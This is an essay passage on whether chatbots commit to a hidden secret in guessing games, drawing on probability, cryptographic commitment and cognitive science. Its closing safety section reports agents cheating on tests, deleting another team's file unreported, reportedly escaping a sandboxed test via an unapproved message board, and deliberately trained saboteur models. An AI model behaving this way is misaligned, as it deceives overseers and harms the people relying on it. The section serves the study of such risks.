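A stored object counts as chosen because the host bases later answers on the record, so questions and casual remarks can't change the object while the record stays the same. The host also has to keep the record, which Gemini 3 apparently failed to do when "GALAXY" became "JUNGLE". If the host can edit its notes, the object stays fixed only if the host leaves them alone, and a remark about violins might lead it to cross out "planet".

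## The view that consistent answers are all that commitment requires

Both objections try to show that a chatbot has chosen an object. A third, deflationary response reduces having chosen an object to giving answers that fit one. On this view, if some object fits every answer in a game, the guesser has had everything twenty questions can offer, and whether the host "really" chose that object at the start cannot be tested.

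A commenter in the 2023 LessWrong thread took this view of the number-guessing game. The commenter argued that if one person says the model had chosen a number by the time it replied "Ready" and another says it hadn't, neither can prove the other wrong as long as the later answers are correct. The commenter therefore called the question non-scientific and compared it to philosophers' puzzles about zombies, imaginary beings that behave just like people but have no experiences. Another participant observed that the two sides agreed about the mechanics and did not seem to be making different predictions.

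The view would be well supported if a host with no secret could play exactly like a host with one. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that this is possible in Bulls-and-Cows.

### Choosing the secret during the game

A smaller game shows how it works. An honest host picks a number from 1 to 10 at random, and the guesser asks whether it is 1, then 2, and so on. The yes is equally likely to come at any of the ten questions. A second host picks nothing in advance. For each question, it draws a random number from those it has not yet denied, answers as that number requires, and then forgets the number. To say yes at the third question, it must deny 1, deny 2, and then draw 3 from the eight numbers left:

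9/10 × 8/9 × 1/8 = 1/10

The other positions work out the same way, so the guesser sees each possible game equally often from both hosts.

This is an example of the principle of deferred decisions, which lets someone calculating probabilities treat random choices as made during a process instead of all at the start. McGregor (2020), in *Principle of Deferred Decisions & Stable Matchings*, applies it to clock solitaire. The player deals a shuffled pack into 13 piles, one for each card value, and takes the first card from the king pile. Each card's value determines which pile the next card comes from. The game always ends with a king, and the player wins only if the fourth king is the last of the 52 cards. We can pretend that each card is chosen only when the player turns it over, with every unseen card equally likely, which avoids the impractical task of working through every arrangement of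 the piles. The last card is then a king with probability 4/52, so the player wins one game in 13.

The same reasoning applies to the 27,216 possible secrets in Bulls-and-Cows. Write |Cₜ| for the number of secrets that fit the first t answers. An honest host with a random secret gives a particular series of answers with probability |Cₜ|/27,216, because exactly |Cₜ| secrets produce that series. The other host draws a random remaining secret at every turn, so the probability of each answer is the share of the remaining secrets that would produce it. Multiplying these shares gives:

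|C₁|/27,216 × |C₂|/|C₁| × … × |Cₜ|/|Cₜ₋₁| = |Cₜ|/27,216

All the intermediate terms cancel, and the result is the same as for the honest host. The guesser's strategy makes no difference, as long as the guesser sees only the answers. The secret does not have to be uniformly random either. If an honest host prefers some numbers, the other host can imitate it by drawing from the remaining numbers in the same proportions.

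Kocakir and Ugurdag call the second host the superposition host. They simulated 300 games with each host, using a guesser that always chose at random from the secrets still possible. Games with either host took 5.92 guesses on average, with the same spread. The calculation shows that this match was not due to chance. Even a guesser who played thousands of separate games could not tell the two hosts apart by their answers.

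### A consistent host that cheats

A host can also answer consistently while working against the guesser. For each guess, this host counts how many secrets each possible answer would leave and gives the answer that leaves the most. Kocakir and Ugurdag call it the evil host, after a version of Hangman in which the host similarly avoids the guesser's letters. In the game with ten numbers, the evil host says no nine times and yes only to the last number, whereas an honest host says yes after 5.5 questions on average.

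| Host | Average guesses | Shortest game | Longest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.92 | 3 | 8 |
| Superposition | 5.92 | 2 | 8 |
| Evil | 8.37 | 7 | 10 |

There is always a secret that fits all the evil host's answers, but the host's games are 41 per cent longer. *Adversary Arguments* (Erickson 2009) compares this kind of host to a dealer running three-card monte. A tourist bets on which of three face-down cards is the queen, which the dealer has already hidden up a sleeve. Whichever card the tourist picks is black, and the dealer then slips the queen under one of the cards and pretends it was there all along. Computer scientists use imaginary hosts like this to prove how many questions a problem requires. The proofs work because a guesser who sees only the answers can't distinguish such a host from one that chose a secret in advance.

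If commitment required only consistent answers, the evil host would be as committed as the honest one. But the evil host's guesser can fairly complain that the host kept changing the secret to avoid the guesses. A supporter of the deflationary view could therefore also require that the answers come up as often as they would if the secret were chosen at random.

Repeated games can test this. In the simulations, the honest host finished within seven guesses in at least 90 per cent of games, while the evil host took more than seven in 298 of 300. One long game is suspicious, and three or four in a row would be strong evidence of cheating. A host that dodged guesses only occasionally would take longer to catch. The amended view excludes the evil host and accepts the superposition host, but under it consistent answers are no longer enough.

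### Replaying a game

A guesser who can copy or regenerate the conversation can also distinguish the superposition host from the honest one. A commenter on *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* helps explain why by pointing out that drawing one word at a time, with the right probabilities, is mathematically the same as drawing a complete text all at once. We can imagine that a host likewise draws a whole book of answers before the game, with a reply for every series of questions the guesser might ask. The same secret fits every reply in an honest host's book, while different series of questions lead to different secrets in the superposition host's book.

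A single game follows only one route through the book, and the two books look alike on any one route. Copying the conversation and asking a different question opens a second route. The fork tests by Baldelli and colleagues did this, so they could expose hosts whose answers looked fine within each game.

Regenerating the reveal also works, but it works best early in the game. In the simulations with an honest host, a median of 542 secrets still fitted the transcript after two guesses. A superposition host with 542 secrets left that reveals its number twice from the same transcript has a 1 in 542 chance of giving the same number both times. After four guesses the median was five, so the chance is one in five. Once only one secret is left, the honest host and the superposition host must both name it, so regenerating the reveal can't distinguish them.

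So the two sides in the forum thread disagreed about something observable. In one comment, rif a. saurous predicted that different questions could lead to different numbers and suggested testing this by running the model several times from the same seed or copying its state just after "Ready".

Shkolnikov has since run a closely related test. When models were only told to choose one of ten options secretly, their later reports were spread over all ten. When sampling instead picked an option and it was added to the conversation history, the model's later preference matched it in about 99 per cent of branches. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as proof that the choice already existed. It would be hard to call this a mistake if the timing of the choice made no observable difference.

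A deflationist might answer that copying a conversation is not a move in twenty questions, and that nobody can rewind a human host. The second point is true of people, but users can often regenerate a chatbot's reply with one click, and a test doesn't have to be part of the game to give a question content. The deflationist can still make a more modest claim about value, that someone who only wants to play one enjoyable game has no reason to prefer an honest host to a superposition host.

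### How real answers compare with the ideal

The superposition host is also much better at the game than existing chatbots seem to be. Keeping every answer consistent soon becomes hard. For a first guess of 12345 there are 20 possible answers, some much more common than others. Only ten secrets have three of the digits in the right place and the other two in the wrong place, while nearly half of all secrets contain exactly two or three of the digits with none in the right place. By the middle of a typical game, almost every possible answer would contradict an earlier one.

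Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that ignores the history altogether. It gives each answer as often as a random secret would produce it, so each one looks plausible by itself. The share of games in which no secret fitted all the answers rose quickly:

| Turn | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 7 | 100% |

They also simulated hosts that usually behave like the superposition host but sometimes ignore the history. A host that took the history into account on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games. That share rose to 24 per cent when the host did so on 90 per cent of turns, and to 41 per cent when it did so on 80 per cent.

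These rates are high because once no secret fits the answers given so far, no later answer can repair the contradiction. In a game of six guesses, a host that is 95 per cent reliable has about a 23 per cent chance of at least one lapse after the first guess. Roughly half of the games with a lapse still avoid a contradiction, because an answer that ignores the earlier ones can happen to fit them.

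ChatGPT's voice mode did worse than any of these mostly reliable hosts. Kocakir and Ugurdag played their five games on 26 November 2026, in Turkish, with each game in a new chat. A web page on a laptop read the guesses aloud to a phone running ChatGPT, and an experimenter typed in the spoken scores. The page chose every guess at random from the numbers that fitted all the previous scores.

| Game | Turn of first contradiction | Secrets left before it | Number named at the end | Scores that number contradicts |
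|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12450 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 46780 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 63751 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 34785 | 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | None ("forgotten") | – |

Before the contradictions appeared, the number of possible secrets fell about as fast as it does with an honest host, so the early answers looked like normal play. In the fourth game, when the page guessed 73685, the only secret still possible, ChatGPT said that just two of its digits were in the right place. In the fifth game, ChatGPT gave the same score five times in a row, which suggests that it was repeating itself rather than scoring the guesses.

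Scoring mistakes could explain the contradictions, but the numbers ChatGPT named at the end make this less likely. If its secret in the first game had really been 12450, it would have got all eight scores wrong.

The games also fail the deflationary test, because no single number fitted all the answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag estimate that, of their simulated hosts, the closest match to ChatGPT respects the history on about 30 per cent of turns. The results are reasonably compatible with any rate up to about 60 per cent. A host that respected the history on 80 per cent of turns would have only about a 1.3 per cent chance of contradicting itself in all five games.

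Five games are too few to establish a precise failure rate. If ChatGPT contradicted itself in only 55 per cent of such games, it would still do so in all five about one time in 20. All the games took place on one day, on one account and in one language, so they provide little evidence about typed chats or other models. The simulated hosts also lapse independently from turn to turn, while a real model may fail more often late in a game, when the history is longer.

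ChatGPT's long-term memory feature was switched on, so an earlier game could in principle have affected a later one. The feature probably did not store the host's secret, because such features store facts about the user. When Baldelli and colleagues tested four memory systems that retrieve material from past conversation, none scored above 14 per cent in Hangman, about the same as the plain models. OpenAI does not document whether the voice product keeps hidden reasoning between turns. The experimenters did not fork any of the games, so they have no direct evidence of how ChatGPT would have answered different guesses.

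### Sealing the secret before the first guess

A cryptographic method can check for an earlier choice within a single game, with no copying. It goes back to *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), in which a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then have to take Alice's word that he has lost. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number and sends Bob a scrambled form of it, made with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob scrambles it himself to check that the result matches what she sent.

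Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, compare this kind of scheme to a locked box. The sender puts a message in the box, hands the box over, and provides the key later. The scheme needs two properties:

- Hiding: the receiver learns nothing useful about the message before the sender opens the box.
- Binding: the sender can't open the box to show a different message.

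In the Bulls-and-Cows protocol that Kocakir and Ugurdag propose, the server joins a random 128-bit salt ρ to the secret s and publishes the fingerprint

h = SHA256(ρ ‖ s)

before the first guess. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Binding holds because the server would need a second pair of salt and number with the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The salt provides the hiding, since the guesser would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts with each number.

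Halevi and Micali caution that a hash function can leak part of its input even when matching pairs are practically impossible to find and the input includes random padding. Hiding in the Bulls-and-Cows protocol therefore depends on SHA-256 having no such leak, which is a stronger assumption than binding needs. Halevi and Micali's own scheme is more elaborate but avoids the extra assumption.

After the server reveals the number and the salt, the guesser can check the fingerprint and rescore every guess. If everything matches, the server picked the number before the first guess and all its answers were true of that number. A superposition host could publish the fingerprint of an arbitrary number and then play as usual, but it would pass only once in 27,216 games, when the secret its answers led to happened to match that number. The evil host would also fail the check unless it stopped dodging.

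The check shows when the server picked its number, but not whether the language model is committed to anything. In this protocol, ordinary code scores each guess and the model only announces the result. The model can't read the number before the reveal, so a user can't persuade it to reveal the number early. A simpler alternative is to put the number in a hidden message that the model can read. The model would then have a fixed number to work from, but it could still score guesses incorrectly or leak the number, and the guesser would have no proof that the number was there from the start.

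The lack of a fingerprint published in advance is not evidence that a host has no secret. A host that always plays "planet" has a secret without publishing anything, and so does a person who has thought of a dog.

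## Whether human answers are fixed in a stronger sense

Shanahan and colleagues contrast the chatbot with a human host, who "would (or should)" pick an object at random and commit to it for the rest of the game. The rules require this, but the paper gives no evidence that people actually do it. If people also settle on their objects as they go along, the chatbot's lack of a fixed object is less unusual than the argument suggests.

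Determinism doesn't separate the two cases. Suppose that brains are deterministic, and write b for the state of a person's brain just after they say "ready". Leaving aside other inputs, such as noises in the room, the object they name at the end is:

object = F(b, x₁, …, xₙ)

This has the same form as the equation for a chatbot with greedy decoding, with b in place of the prompt. It holds both for a person who has thought of a dog and for one who said "ready" without thinking of anything. Even if brains are not deterministic, the first person has a dog in mind and the second has nothing in mind.

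### Copying a person

Suppose a person thinks of a dog and says "ready", and someone could then copy them and ask each copy, in a separate room, a different question. One copy should say yes to "Is it alive?", another should say no to "Is it an instrument?", and all of them should name a dog at the end. The person's choice would then have question-independence, which the plain chatbots mostly lacked in the fork tests.

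A person could also fail to have a fixed answer. Someone who said "ready" before choosing an object might think of a dog in one room, after a question about animals, and a violin in another, after a question about music.

A copy of a chatbot's conversation contains only the text, which the same weights then process, while a copy of a person also contains whatever the person thought before saying "ready", which the transcript leaves out. A commenter on *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* drew this contrast, saying human thoughts "exist separately from the text being written". Benzon doubted that talk of hidden thoughts explained anything, and asked, "Where do they hide?"

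### Rewinding a person after every word

The same thread includes a thought experiment in which a person's brain rewinds after every word. In twenty questions, the result depends on how far back the brain rewinds.

Suppose a person's memory is reset after each answer to what it was before the game. Each time, they read a transcript in which a host has said "ready" and answered some questions, and they have to supply the next answer without being told the object. After learning that the object is alive and has four legs, they might think of a dog. At the next question they have forgotten the dog and might think of a horse. This person is a transcript-only host, and may do no better than a chatbot at keeping to one object.

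Now suppose the person first thinks of a dog, and the rewinding always goes back to the moment just after that. The restored brain state includes the thought of the dog. The person forgets every question but still remembers the dog, so all their answers can fit it.

In both versions the person loses all memory of the previous turn, but they can be sure of keeping one object only in the second. So a person can forget each turn and still be committed to an object, as long as the state restored each time already includes the choice. A plain chatbot resembles the first version, because its weights were set before the game and everything else comes from the text.

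### How much of the object people settle

Even a person who has thought of a dog may not have thought of a breed. In *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023) ran five studies with more than 1,800 participants to examine how much people leave out of the scenes they imagine. For one scene, participants pictured, as vividly as they could, a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. They then said whether each of nine properties, such as the colour of the ball and of the person's hair, had been part of their image.

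Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, a report on the research, says that 78 per cent of people had left out at least two of the nine details. They usually pictured the ball's size and the table's shape, but often not the person's height or hair colour. Ullman (2023), in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, describes a similar pattern for other scenes. Nearly everyone had settled where a person was in relation to an animal, but very few had settled the person's clothes, age or build.

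The researchers also checked whether people had forgotten these details by adding answers such as "I don't know" and "I don't remember", which hardly anyone chose. Some people who called their image extremely vivid had not given the ball a colour, so the effect was not limited to people with weak imaginations.

In the last study, the researchers no longer let people say that a property was not part of their image and asked them to describe it instead. About 80 per cent of people in the earlier studies had said that the person's clothes were not in their image, but 99 per cent now described the clothes, sometimes in great detail. Ullman thinks they probably filled in the details when asked, though he can't rule out that they had pictured them all along.

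A guesser's question could have the same effect. Copies of a host who had thought of a dog might all stick to a dog but settle on different breeds. One copy, asked whether the object would fit in a handbag, might picture a chihuahua and say yes. Another, asked whether the object could pull a sledge, might picture a husky and also say yes. The host would have the same object whatever the guesser asked if the objects are kinds such as dogs and violins, but not if they are breeds. Shanahan and colleagues' picture of a set of possibilities that shrinks with each answer could therefore also apply to people, on a smaller scale.

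Critics of this research could argue that people imagine complete scenes and then fail to notice parts of them, as they do with real scenes. *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, a follow-up preprint with 3,895 participants in all, tested this by briefly showing people real pictures. The details they missed in the pictures did not correlate with those that people left out of imagined scenes. Ullman had predicted little or no correlation. The preprint also found that people build a scene in a regular order, first the main things in it and where they are, then physical properties, then colour and texture. A host who thinks of a dog first and its coat later would fit this order.

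Arslan and Kominsky (2025), in *Blind spots in the mind’s eye*, found similar results using a short story about a truck and a cow. Their 38 participants reported imagining 54 per cent of nine features on average, and nobody had imagined all nine. In another experiment, 15 people read a story in which the sun shone from two opposite directions, and only two noticed the contradiction. So the details people imagine can be inconsistent, and a human host might contradict themselves about the dog's size without noticing.

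These studies all rely on people's reports of their own mental images. They also concern details that the instructions left open, whereas the rules of twenty questions require the host to choose an object. A host can think of the word "dog" without picturing anything. The studies therefore give no reason to doubt that people can choose an object, but they suggest that the choice may be less specific than it feels.

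### Where the brain keeps a secret between questions

Neuroscientists have two main answers to Benzon's question about where thoughts hide. On the older view, the neurons that represent the dog keep firing while the host listens to the guesser. On the newer view, those neurons can stop firing because a temporary change in their synapses, the connections between them, preserves the information about the dog.

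The best-known model of the second kind is *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008) by Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at its outgoing synapses, and for a short time they pass on signals more readily. Write u for how readily a synapse does this, U for its resting value and u₀ for its value just after the neuron has fired. Without further firing, the effect fades:

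u(t) = U + (u₀ − U) exp(−t / τ)

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks set τ at 1.5 seconds, so neurons that have just represented a dog stay more strongly connected to one another for a short time after they stop firing. During that time, a weak, unspecific signal can make them fire again without activating the neurons for a violin. About 37 per cent of the boost remains after 1.5 seconds, and less than 4 per cent after five seconds. A game of twenty questions lasts for minutes, so the host's brain would have to refresh the boost with occasional bursts of firing or also rely on longer-lasting memory.

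While the neurons are quiet, the brain has only a tendency to recall the dog when prompted. This is closer to a disposition than to a running record, so it supports the dispositional view. If quiet synapses can hold a person's choice, the lack of an active record can't by itself show that a chatbot has made no choice.

The evidence on how often the brain stores things this way is mixed, partly because most recording methods detect only activity. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour* (2017), tried to get around this limit by "pinging" the brain, much as sonar finds objects that make no sound. They showed 30 people two striped patterns at different angles and then told them which one they would need. During the wait, the researchers flashed a neutral image that was the same on every trial. They could use the electrical response to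 the flash, measured on the scalp, to estimate the angle of the pattern people were remembering, but not of the one they could forget.

In a second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns but needed one before the other. The researchers soon could no longer detect the signal for the pattern needed later, but the flash revealed it again. Wolff and colleagues inferred that the brain had stored that pattern in a hidden state, possibly in the synapses.

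Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the recordings and detected the supposedly silent pattern throughout the wait in the strength of alpha waves, a rhythm of roughly ten cycles per second. They concluded instead that the pattern had been active all along, and that the flash may only have reduced the noise that obscured it. In a 2022 *Correction*, they withdrew one of their plots of the response to the flash because a processing step had introduced a spurious signal, but the alpha-wave finding did not depend on that plot.

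Later work has not settled the matter, and Karabay, Wolff and colleagues describe the debate as ongoing in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* (2025). *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024) used coloured discs instead of stripes. The flash revealed both the colour people needed and the one they did not, but alpha waves carried a lasting trace only of the first, which suggests that some memories do go quiet. MIT News reported in 2023 that researchers had trained artificial networks on an animal's memory task and found that only those with temporary synaptic change reproduced the activity in the animal's brain. By contrast, *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) cites evidence that errors are more likely on trials with weaker continuous firing.

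Both accounts give a person something that a host with only the transcript lacks. A synaptic trace may be a disposition, but it forms during the game, when the person thinks of the dog, whereas the chatbot's weights stay the same from one game to the next. The person can therefore form a disposition towards a dog today and a violin tomorrow in response to the same request.

Each trial in these experiments lasted only seconds, and the experimenters supplied the patterns. The results show how the brain might hold an object in mind, but not whether a person who says "ready" has chosen one.

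### Reading a choice before the person reports it

If people choose privately, we should be able to find some sign of the choice in their brains before they report it. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, looked for such signs in 14 people. On each trial, a person in a brain scanner chose between two striped patterns, one vertical and one horizontal, in different colours. On deciding, the person pressed a button, which was the same for both patterns, then imagined the chosen pattern for ten seconds and only afterwards reported which it was.

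A computer program identified the imagined pattern from activity in visual areas of the brain during those ten seconds 64 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For patterns that people saw, its accuracy reached 92 per cent. The prompt was the same on every trial, and people chose each pattern about half the time. The same prompt therefore led to different brain states, which carried information about a choice the person had not yet reported. In a transcript-only host, identical text always leads to the same state.

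This falls far short of reading a secret in twenty questions. At 69 per cent accuracy, the program extracted about a tenth of the information that one reliable answer in the game can give. People were also picturing the pattern the whole time, and nobody questioned them about it. The experiment therefore shows that a choice can exist before the report, but not that the choice would stay the same if the questions were different.

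Koenig-Robert and Pearson could also predict the choice, at better than chance, from brain activity up to 11 seconds before the button press. But people took about five and a half seconds on average to decide, so 11 seconds before the press the trial had usually not begun, and the prediction doesn't show that they had already chosen. Koenig-Robert and Pearson favor the explanation that weak images arise spontaneously in the brain and influence a decision the person makes later, perhaps consciously. In Audi's terms from the debate about belief, such a person is at most disposed to choose a pattern.

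The early predictions have other weaknesses. People switched patterns between trials 58.59 per cent of the time, so a program could reach that accuracy by always predicting a switch. To avoid this, the researchers trained a program only on brain activity recorded while people looked at patterns. It still predicted their choices in advance, but the effect was modest. The researchers also could not entirely rule out that people in the scanner started imagining a pattern before pressing the button, although a separate test with eight of the participants found no sign of this.

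### Wheeler's twenty questions

People can also host a game without choosing anything. The physicist John Wheeler often told a story about an after-dinner game of twenty questions in which he left the room so that the other guests could agree on a word. They kept him waiting for a long time, and they were all smiling when he came back. He learned that the word was not an animal, that it was a mineral, and that it was not green but white. The answers came quickly at first, then took longer and longer. Finally he asked whether it was a cloud. The guest said yes, and everyone burst out laughing.

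The guests had agreed not to choose a word in advance. Each could answer as they liked, as long as they had in mind some word that fitted their own answer and all the earlier ones. If Wheeler had asked different questions, or the same ones in a different order, he would have ended up with a different word. He compared this to quantum physics, where, in his view, an experimenter's questions help to determine what there is to find.

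The guests played much like the superposition host in Bulls-and-Cows. Each guest had a word while answering, but the group had none.

The slow answers in Wheeler's game were a clue that the guests had not agreed on a word. A host who has thought of a cloud only needs to check each question against clouds, whereas the guests had to find a word that fitted a growing list of answers. Timing would be a poorer clue with a chatbot that has no hidden reasoning, because it does roughly the same amount of computation per token whether or not it is keeping to one object.

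### Dennett's dream-guessing game

Daniel Dennett describes a stricter version of the joke in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). One player leaves the room, believing that someone will tell the others about a recent dream, and returns to work out what happened in it by asking yes-or-no questions. But nobody has described a dream. The others say yes if the last letter of the question is in the first half of the alphabet and no if it is in the second half, unless that would contradict an earlier answer.

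In Dennett's example, the player asks, "Is the dream about a girl?" The question ends in L, so the answer is yes. Later the player asks, "Are there any female characters in it?" This ends in T, but the others still have to say yes because they have already said the dream is about a girl. The player gradually puts together a strange story and may start to wonder about the person who dreamed it, although the story comes only from the player's own questions.

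Unlike Wheeler's guests, these players can't choose their answers. As long as everyone follows the rule, the wording and order of the questions determine every answer, so the group acts as a deterministic host. Yet there is no dream, and a slight change of wording can alter the story. If the first question is "Was there a dog?", the answer is yes because the question ends in G, but if it is "Were there any dogs?", the answer is no. Anyone who thinks that determinism commits a chatbot to its object would have to say that these players were committed to a dream.

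Both games need a group that is in on the joke, but one person could follow either rule alone. They work as jokes only because the guesser expects the host to have a secret. They show that people can keep a game consistent without a secret, but they don't show how often an ordinary host who says "ready" plays this way.

### Where the human case is stronger

A person who has thought of a dog has that object in mind before the questions begin, and could have had a different one in mind in another game that opened with the same words. A host that has only the transcript can't reliably combine these two properties.

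| Host | Settled on one object before the questions | Object can differ after the same opening |
|---|---|---|
| Person who has thought of a dog | Yes | Yes |
| Wheeler's guests | No | Yes |
| Transcript-only host with a favourite | In part | No |
| Chatbot that keeps a private note | Yes | Yes |

The "opening" in the table includes the host's own first reply. A transcript-only host that always plays "planet" can stick with that word as firmly as a person would, but it can't privately switch to "violin" for the next game.

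The last row shows that the difference comes from private memory, which a chatbot can have too. If a person lost that memory after every word, and their brain always returned to its state before the game, their answer would be no more fixed than a plain chatbot's. In an ordinary game, whether the answer is a dog or a violin is probably more fixed for a person than for a plain chatbot. Whether it is a husky or a chihuahua may be little or no more fixed, because many people will not have chosen a breed until the guesser asks.

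## Which kind of commitment matters for safety

A chatbot that switches from a cup to a whisk during twenty questions does little harm. But companies now let language models edit files, write code and act online, and the people who oversee these systems need to know what the models will do and whether their statements about themselves are true. Overseers need more than one notion of commitment to answer these questions.

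### Replaying an incident

The determinism objection assumes that the same transcript always produces the same output. That property is useful after something has gone wrong. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a store of build files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

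The log shows what such an agent did, but a replay can help explain why. If the agent deletes the file again when rerun from the same transcript, an investigator can add a line saying that another team needs the file, or soften the instruction to save space, and see which change prevents the deletion. One run of each version is enough if the system is deterministic, but if outputs vary from run to run, the investigator needs many runs of each to tell whether a change made a difference.

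An exact replay needs everything that went into the original computation, including the weights, the results of every tool the agent used, any hidden reasoning, the seed if the software sampled, and arithmetic that doesn't vary with the server's load. Groups of agents that exchange messages are harder to replay, because each message becomes an input for any agent that reads it. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. To rerun the whole group, an investigator would also have to reproduce the order in which the messages arrived.

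Even a perfect replay covers only one path, and a different prompt can lead to very different behaviour. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with three prompts per task. Some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test's own files. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 8.5 per cent with one that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating.

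The study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and prompt, so each model had only 23 runs per prompt, and a small increase could be due to chance. An investigator who replayed one of these runs exactly would learn why the model cheated on that task with that prompt, but very little about how often it cheats.

### Rates over many runs and prompts

Before releasing a system, a developer needs to know how often it will misbehave across all the prompts users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows a particular behaviour. Repeating the regeneration test many times and counting how often the behaviour appears would estimate this probability.

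If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ … pₙ and each gets one reply, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose each query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad reply. The chance of at least one bad reply is then about 1 per cent over 100 queries and 99.995 per cent over 100,000. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments, where the total risk could be high even though no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

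They also devised a way to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a small test. They estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, take the ten highest, and extend the trend. In this trend, the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1 per cent and the worst of 1,000 has 1 per cent, the logarithm has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 4.6 per cent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

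Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000 in tests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For this they generated 100,000 sets of instructions, each giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a different job and personality, and had it answer multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice.

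These questions were synthetic, and a model may behave differently when it can write freely. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment, and this assumption fails if users change their prompts in response to the model's replies.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove this kind of risk, but it changes which prompts are dangerous. Suppose a model can give either a harmless or a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts. The harmful answer has a probability of 0.01 for 990 of the prompts and 0.6 for the other ten.

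| Prompts | Probability of harmful answer | Harmful answers expected with sampling | Harmful answers with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |

The total falls from about 16 to ten, but those ten prompts now fail every time, so anyone who finds one can repeat the failure. The model's answer to every prompt is settled in advance, but the developer still has to find out how many of those answers are harmful.

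Public safety tests also measure rates. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent).

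Even the lowest of these rates would add up in heavy use. If an agent had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating in each run, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be about 55 per cent. The averages can also hide very different tendencies. A model would score 8 per cent if it cheated in 8 per cent of runs in every scenario, but also if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company whose work resembled one of those two scenarios would see cheating much more often than the average suggests.

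The estimates are uncertain too. Faisal gives a rate of 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reads each run may miss cases.

### Harmful dispositions without a plan

A model can be dangerous without having written a plan anywhere. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company so it could test whether its safety audits would detect them. The models learned to delete data, break code, or give unhelpful answers, and generally did so only when people inside Anthropic were using them.

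Such a model can produce the harmful behaviour afresh whenever the text indicates that it is working inside Anthropic, just as the host arrives at "planet" every time it processes the opening prompt. It doesn't need a stored decision to sabotage anyone, so searching its notes for a plan might turn up nothing. Training can put a specific tendency into the weights without any mention of it in the prompt, as it did in the models trained to hint at a secret word.

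The standard for commitment in twenty questions is too strict for judging safety. It requires the host's word not to depend on the questions, so a host that defends "planet" only after certain remarks has not properly committed to it. A model that deletes data only inside one company is also context-dependent, but it is still unsafe for that company. A safety team has to look for harmful tendencies that appear only in certain contexts, or only some of the time.

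Narrow tendencies are also easy to miss. If one test prompt in 10,000 looks like internal use at Anthropic, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing them all. Forecasting from the highest observed probabilities doesn't help much in that case, because those probabilities all come from prompts that do not trigger the sabotage. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the most extreme cases. An auditor would have to guess the trigger, or find signs of the tendency inside the network.

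Anthropic calls these models "overt" saboteurs because it did not train them to hide what they were doing or evade the audits. It also created the tendency to sabotage deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces that tendency. There is some evidence that ordinary training can produce it. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment.

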